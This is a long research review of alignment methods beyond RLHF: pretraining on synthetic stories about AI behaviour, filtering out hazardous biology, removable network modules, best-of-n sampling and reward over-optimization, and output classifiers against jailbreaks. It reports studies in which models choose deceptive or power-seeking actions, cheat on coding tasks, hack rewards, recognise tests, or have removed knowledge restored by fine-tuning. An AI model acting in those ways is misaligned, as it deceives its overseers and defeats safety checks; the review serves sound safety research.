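
The reward behind GPT-4o's flattery and the instructions behind Grok's posts both took effect after pretraining. Developers can also intervene earlier, by choosing a model's pretraining text or by designing the network so that they can remove part of it later. Both methods can limit a model's knowledge, and the choice of text can also affect how it tends to behave. The evidence for lasting effects is much stronger for knowledge than for behaviour, where two studies from early 2026 seem to contradict each other.

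### Stories about AI in the training text

The web contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that AI assistants behave badly, and then behave that way when it acts as one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI, including news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these two models was given documents in which the AI chose a harmful action, and the other was given documents in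 which it chose a responsible one.

The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. Another 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents.

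| Training text | Misalignment, scenarios with matching documents | Misalignment, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about responsible AI taught the model more than the answers to particular questions, because the score fell almost as far on scenarios that no document covered. Adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about such dilemmas, while the added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it.

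All four models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about responsible AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25. The model trained on text about harmful AI now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

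The comparison favored pretraining over post-training. The pretraining documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, which were also the subjects of the test, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language. The documents also lowered scores on ability tests. After post-training, the average across seven tests was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.45 for the one trained on documents about responsible AI throughout pretraining, with the largest losses on simple science questions and physical common sense.

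In theory, RLHF could produce a change of the same size from a very slight preference among raters. With β = 0.1, if raters preferred the responsible action only about 55% of the time, the ideal policy's chance of making the harmful choice would fall from 45% to 9%. The main argument for intervening in pretraining is therefore that raters can compare answers in only a limited number of situations, and a model that has learned to predict good behavior from AI may also behave well in the rest.

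### OpenAI's test on realistic tasks

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this hope. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about responsible AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about harmful AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. None had any safety training.

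The three models ranked in the expected order on the original two-option scenarios, but the differences were smaller than before, and all three scored much better than the earlier models. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the two midtrained models mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the model without midtraining. These tests included conversations from ChatGPT traffic, chosen because they tended to provoke deception. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on text about harmful AI did better than the one trained on text about responsible AI.

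The agent tests measured whether the models secretly broke rules, and whether they cheated on programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on both the chat and the agent tests. Six of the seven chat scores improved during reinforcement learning, even though its rewards came from reasoning problems.

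OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, regardless of how the stories ended. It also warns that such documents might make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested, which could improve its scores without improving its behaviour in use.

### Which differences could explain the results

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
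|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens spread through training, or about 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, no safety examples |
| Tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, chat and agent tasks |

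Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of tests. Both studies found an effect on the two-option scenarios, but only OpenAI ran agent tasks, which the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to attempt. The documents might not have changed those models' behaviour as agents either. The effect did extend to scenarios without matching documents, but the question format was the same.

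The effect of model size is harder to assess. Even without the documents, the larger model chose the responsible action much more often than the smaller one, so the documents had less room to improve its score. That could explain why they made less difference on the shared scenarios, but not why they made none on the agent tests.

The timing of the added documents seemed unimportant in the first study. When Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of documents only after midtraining, the post-trained model's misalignment score was two points worse than with documents throughout. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that early insertion mattered a great deal for dilemmas unlike those in training. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant character, guided by a written constitution,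 responded in the first person to what it had just read. They compared two models with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same text overall, one with the comments from the start and the other with them only at the end of pretraining.

After identical SFT, the early model followed the constitution more closely and made fewer harmful choices in dilemmas the training had not targeted. On those dilemmas, the late model did no better than one that had seen no comments. The early model's advantage over the late one was about 4 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion. But for resistance to jailbreaks, inserting the comments late worked at least as well as inserting them early.

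OpenAI's documents may therefore have come too late to affect unfamiliar situations. Even early insertion helped on the dilemmas only when the later SFT answers were written in the voice of the same assistant character, and OpenAI's post-training contained nothing comparable. Minder and colleagues measured these values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, and did not test whether the benefit persists after reinforcement learning.

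The type of post-training could explain the rest. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter that sets out a fair order for choosing crews. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%. The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

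Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents. With a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when SFT taught the task, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning taught it. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, they could have learned the stories about responsible AI without acting on them. The shipping rules were fictional and most conditions had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

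*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Anthropic. As Baines and colleagues summarize it, training on documents about Claude's constitution improved the model's behaviour on unfamiliar agent tests, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. The content of the documents may also matter, since Anthropic's were about the principles its own model should follow, while OpenAI's were mostly stories about fictional systems.

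Neither of the two main studies compares pretraining data with RLHF. In OpenAI's study, reasoning training outweighed the documents, but the models had no preference training, and the reasoning training used no human feedback. The first study took its preference pairs from Olmo 3's recipe, in which language models made most of the judgments. A fairer comparison would start with base models trained with and without the documents, train some copies of each on human comparisons of the same dilemmas, and test all of them as agents.

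### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Training text has clearer effects on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One of these was later the starting point for the ordinary model in the study of AI stories.

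Their filter first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of those terms. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

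The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, whose questions are not themselves dangerous. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

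The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

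If a model knows hazardous facts but has learned to refuse to state them, an attacker who removes the refusal gets them all at once, without having known any of them. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to find them and teach them to it. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be the main obstacle, because anyone who can afford a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably afford ten thousand. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, even though they cover relatively harmless material.

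An attacker can also put the facts in the prompt. When the team gave the models a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of defenses worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The models also had no instruction training, and multiple-choice questions can't measure how much practical help a model would give.

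Filtering seems less useful against bad tendencies than against specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which, after safety training, models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models pretrained with it. They suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact. The study of AI stories fits this explanation fairly well, since filtering lowered the misalignment score by 14 points and adding good examples lowered it by 36.

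### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer who filters pretraining data must decide beforehand what the model should never know. Offering one version to the public and another to vetted virologists would take two training runs, and the model still learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling where in the network learning happens. Normally, every training passage can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the passage's subject, so that knowledge of that subject collects in a known part of the network.

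Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into a method called selective gradient masking. To remove biology, for example, they reserve a small part of every layer for it and train as follows:

| Text | Parts of the network that process it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
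| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule forces the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what they store. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before this step for trusted users.

The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, reserving one in 32 of each layer's attention heads and one in 64 of the hidden units in its feed-forward network for biology, then removed the reserved part. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. When the models did equally well on other subjects, the model with the part removed did worse on biology than either filtered model. Training it to the same general performance as an ordinary model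 took about 5% more computation. Restoring its biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the more heavily filtered model. A model trained normally, biology included, and then put through unlearning (further training meant to erase the biology) needed only 13 million.

The method did better than filtering because it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has specialized in biology, training on an unlabelled passage about cells also changes mostly that part. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

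The models in *Beyond Data Filtering* were tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a related design in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject's modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. The results were close to those of models trained on filtered data at every size, and knowledge was removed more completely in larger models.

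Some of this success may not depend on building the modules in from the start. Roland and colleagues also pretrained a model without the four subjects and then trained a small set of added weights on each one. When every document had a label, this worked about as well. But the built-in modules could work together without interfering, and they worked better when half of the labels were missing. In that case, the model's performance on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With either filtering or the added weights, it matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

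### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These designs require pretraining a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team added eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training steered hazardous text towards the new experts and let it change only those experts and the router, while ordinary text trained the original experts to work without the new ones. The team then removed the new experts and used a light round of unlearning to clean up what remained.

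On a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the full procedure lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Removing the experts caused less than 3 points of that 5.2-point drop, and the earlier steps caused the rest. The paper emphasizes the loss from removing the experts.

The architecture's contribution also varied between models. On Intern-S2, removing the added experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The clean-up by conventional unlearning then lowered it to 29.6%, and so accounted for much of the total drop. The added experts did hold some of the knowledge, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score.

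Jin and colleagues next put the models through SFT on 250 million tokens of general instructions. The Qwen model's score rose to 42.8%, while the best unlearned model's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Intern-S2's score rose more than the Qwen model's, from 29.6% to 55.0%. The team reattached the added experts before SFT and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge the training brought back. The result is therefore relevant to a developer's own post-training, but it doesn't show how well the public version would resist fine-tuning by someone without the added experts.

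### Network design compared with RLHF

There is very little evidence on how architecture compares with RLHF. These studies compare removable parts with filtering, unlearning and added weights, but none includes a model trained by RLHF to refuse hazardous requests. Only Jin and colleagues ran a full round of general SFT after the separation. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or erode the separation.

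A removable part lets developers limit what a model knows, while RLHF mostly changes which of its possible answers the model gives. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to separate behaviours in a reinforcement learning system, but the later language-model studies concern knowledge of a subject or a language.

Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of network design, because they differ in too many ways at once. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models built from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, the reward models kept different biases, but Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text as well as design. Researchers could isolate the effect by pretraining an ordinary network and a mixture of experts on the same text, applying the same SFT and RLHF to both, and comparing how much each model's answers change.

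A test of removable modules would also need to check whether removing one affects anything besides its intended subject. If a developer applied RLHF with the virology module attached, the model might store some of its general habits there, such as admitting uncertainty about medical questions. Removing the module could then take away some of the habits learned from raters, along with the virology knowledge.

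## Best-of-n sampling and output filters: shaping answers after generation

Developers can change which of a model's answers a user receives without changing the model itself. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues describe the reward model in this role as a reranker rather than a training objective. RLHF can use the same reward model, fitted to the same human comparisons, to change the language model's weights. Comparing the two methods helps separate the effect of the raters' preferences from the effect of training the language model on them.

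### How far selection moves a model's answers

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. An answer's rank is u, the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. For a single random draft, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n drafts, u has the density nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 drafts must all score lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies an answer's probability by this density. With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

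The KL divergence from the original model is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.84 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 16 drafts and 3.17 for 64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts it writes. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 drafts and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. Most long answers are at least that rare, but short ones like "yes"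 or "no" are more likely to be repeated.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer selected from n drafts outscores a fresh one from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for 64 drafts. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, which people may disagree with.

### WebGPT: the same reward model, with and without training

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They used about 6,000 human demonstrations for SFT and about 16,000 comparisons for the reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest SFT model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. When the researchers trained that model by reinforcement learning against a reward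 model fitted to the same comparisons, people preferred its answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so the gain from reinforcement learning was less than half the gain from best-of-64 sampling.

The comparison favoured best-of-n sampling in several ways. Each of the 64 drafts could visit different websites, so the system gathered far more information before choosing. The reward model's training data came mostly from SFT and best-of-n answers, which may have made it more reliable on those than on answers from a policy that had moved away from them. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Better tuning of the SFT baseline removed much of the advantage that reinforcement learning had at first seemed to have.

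Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection was hardly better than selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is partly because both exploit the same reward model, and partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's drafts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a similar problem after training with verifiable rewards, where the quality of best-of-n answers fell for large n.

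### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimization begins when true quality falls while the reward score keeps rising. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these smaller models.

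With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

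Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because training can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to reward. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak. WebGPT's result therefore doesn't show that selection beats training in general.

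The methods also differ in how easily a developer can over-optimize. Doubling the number of drafts doubles the compute needed for every answer and adds at most about 0.69 nats of divergence, so compute limits often stop best-of-n before over-optimization becomes severe. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A finished policy takes the same compute to run whether or not training went past the peak gold score. In these experiments a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without one. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings.

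Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimization to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the reward model often overrates the top-scoring draft of many. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to quality, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. The sycophantic replies studied by Shapira and colleagues may be an example, since on some prompts choosing the highest-scoring of more drafts made agreement with a false belief more common.

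Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly except in its top-scoring 5%, where higher scores mean lower quality. A single draft has a 5% chance of falling in that region, but the chance rises to 56% for the highest-scoring of 16 drafts and 96% for the highest-scoring of 64. Khalaf and colleagues simulated cases like this with 60,000 answers to one prompt, and true quality rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew. They reduced this decline with soft best-of-n, which picks among the drafts at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward model's score. A lower λ gives the scores less weight. With errors in only the top 5%, the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts. Finding that λ requires some true scores, for example from a stronger judge.

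How much optimization is useful depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove under simplified assumptions that the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful K by only about 2.3 nats.

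To test the dependence on data, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they trained smaller reward models and found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Reweighting the drafts by exp(r/β), as RLHF's ideal policy would, gave the same pattern. The experiment used no human raters and no trained policy, so it supports the formula for the ideal policy more directly than predictions about PPO.

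### What training the policy adds

Best-of-64 sampling writes and scores 64 answers for each request, while a trained policy writes only one. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage generated about 256,000 answers. A service that used best-of-16 instead would write that many extra drafts in about 17,000 requests. Training also involves updating the weights, which takes more computation than writing the answers, but a popular service would soon use as much computation on extra drafts. Nakano and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped when little computation was available for each answer.

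Extra drafts also bring diminishing returns, even with a perfect judge. If quality follows a normal distribution and N is large, the best of N drafts is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result in its analysis. The exact averages are 1.77 standard deviations for 16 drafts and 3.24 for 1,000, so generating about 62 times as many drafts less than doubles the gain.

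Training also affects answers to prompts for which no reward model is running. NVIDIA's model improved at mathematics and programming after an RLHF stage that contained neither, and ChatGPT mentioned goblins far outside the personality that OpenAI had rewarded. Best-of-n can't have this effect, because choosing between two answers about cooking doesn't change the model's answers about chemistry. For the same reason, it can't cause an alignment tax on tasks where the developer doesn't use it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of RLHF, but they would have to obtain and run the reward model to get the effects of selection.

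Developers can also train a model on the selected answers, a method called rejection sampling. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 and, as Beirami and colleagues note, for Llama 2.

A reward model that selects well may still be a poor basis for training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark and then used each to choose among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers across seven tests. They then trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Most of the reasonably good reward models raised the model's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, the level DPO had reached.

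Several reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when used for training. They were built from a different starting model than the policy, such as Meta's Instruct version of Llama instead of Tülu. One plausible reason is that best-of-n only scores the original model's answers, whereas PPO keeps shifting the model towards answers that the reward model overrates. This is a risk for developers who use someone else's reward model, as the Amazon team did for Rufus-Air, although that team's chat scores still improved.

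### Answers the model never writes

Best-of-n sampling can only return an answer that the model has written. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, because the answer has only 16 chances to appear. If the model writes an answer once in a million attempts, it needs about 693,000 drafts for an even chance of producing it. Reinforcement learning must also sample an answer before rewarding it, but it can work toward a rare answer in stages. It can reinforce a slightly better answer, sample new ones from the changed model, and reinforce the best of those.

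Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this limit through coverage, which describes how readily the original model produces good answers. If it gives a good answer with probability 1%, their coverage number C is 100, and a higher number means worse coverage. They prove that in the worst case any selection method falls short of the good answer's quality by at least

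¼ √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical error of 0.1 sounds small, but a reward model could have it while being right about 99% of answers and completely wrong about the 1% that matter.

In one set of tests on grade-school mathematics, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew. The same researchers designed an alternative that limits how strongly selection can favour rare answers, and its accuracy did not decline with more drafts. It still depends on the original model to produce the answers.

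### Steering while the model writes

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward before an answer is complete. At each step, a value function V estimates the reward the finished answer would earn if a given token came next, and the system chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(V/β). If the model would begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, and V is 1 point higher for "No", then with β = 0.5 the answer begins with "No" 83% of the time. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes how this procedure targets the same KL-limited objective as RLHF without changing the weights.

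The difficulty is that V must score unfinished text repeatedly. Scoring ten candidate tokens at each of 200 steps takes 2,000 evaluations, compared with 16 for best-of-16. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two attempts to reduce this computation. Reward-Augmented Decoding uses a reward model that processes text in one direction only, so scoring each new token takes less computation, and FaRMA calls the reward model less often.

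*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) proposes using the reward model's gradients to choose a few tokens and insert them into the answer during generation. The original model then continues from tokens it might not have generated on its own. This can produce answers that ordinary sampling rarely would, but a flawed reward model could also lead to bad ones.

### Filters that block or replace an answer

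When an output filter blocks an answer from reaching the user, the system shows a refusal or draws another answer. If the system keeps drawing until an answer passes, the permitted answers keep their relative probabilities, and the KL divergence from the original model is −log(share of answers that pass). A filter that stops 1% of answers therefore moves the distribution by only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. Yet that 1% could include every dangerous answer the model would have given, so a small KL divergence can still mean a large effect.

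Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such system, which protects Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company wrote rules that, for instance, allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. It then generated synthetic examples from the rules and trained classifiers on those examples to monitor both requests and answers. The standard for what is allowed comes from the company's written policy, not from raters' comparisons.

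According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for the revised version and its successor:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts |
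| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two protection figures can't show how much safer the second system is, because one is a success rate on a set of attacks and the other counts what human testers discovered in more than 1,700 hours. Anthropic, though, describes the second system as the more robust of the two.

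The second generation uses less compute because it checks most conversations only lightly. A linear probe screens every exchange using activations that Claude already computes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that considers the request and the answer together. The probe can be allowed some false alarms because an alarm triggers a second check before any refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports that the system uses a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design built around the combined check.

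Even with a low error rate, a filter can block more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a filter with a false refusal rate of 0.05% would block about 50 harmless requests in every 100,000, and at most ten attacks. Anthropic's figures don't include how common attacks are in practice.

The first generation's 86% is the success rate of attacks on Claude with its usual safety training but no classifiers. Every request in the test was a deliberate attack, so the figure doesn't mean that safety training fails on 86% of all dangerous requests. The systems with and without classifiers used the same kind of model, and most of these attacks could still get a harmful answer from it when there were no classifiers. Unlike a filter on pretraining data, an output filter leaves the model's knowledge in place, along with its vulnerability to these attacks.
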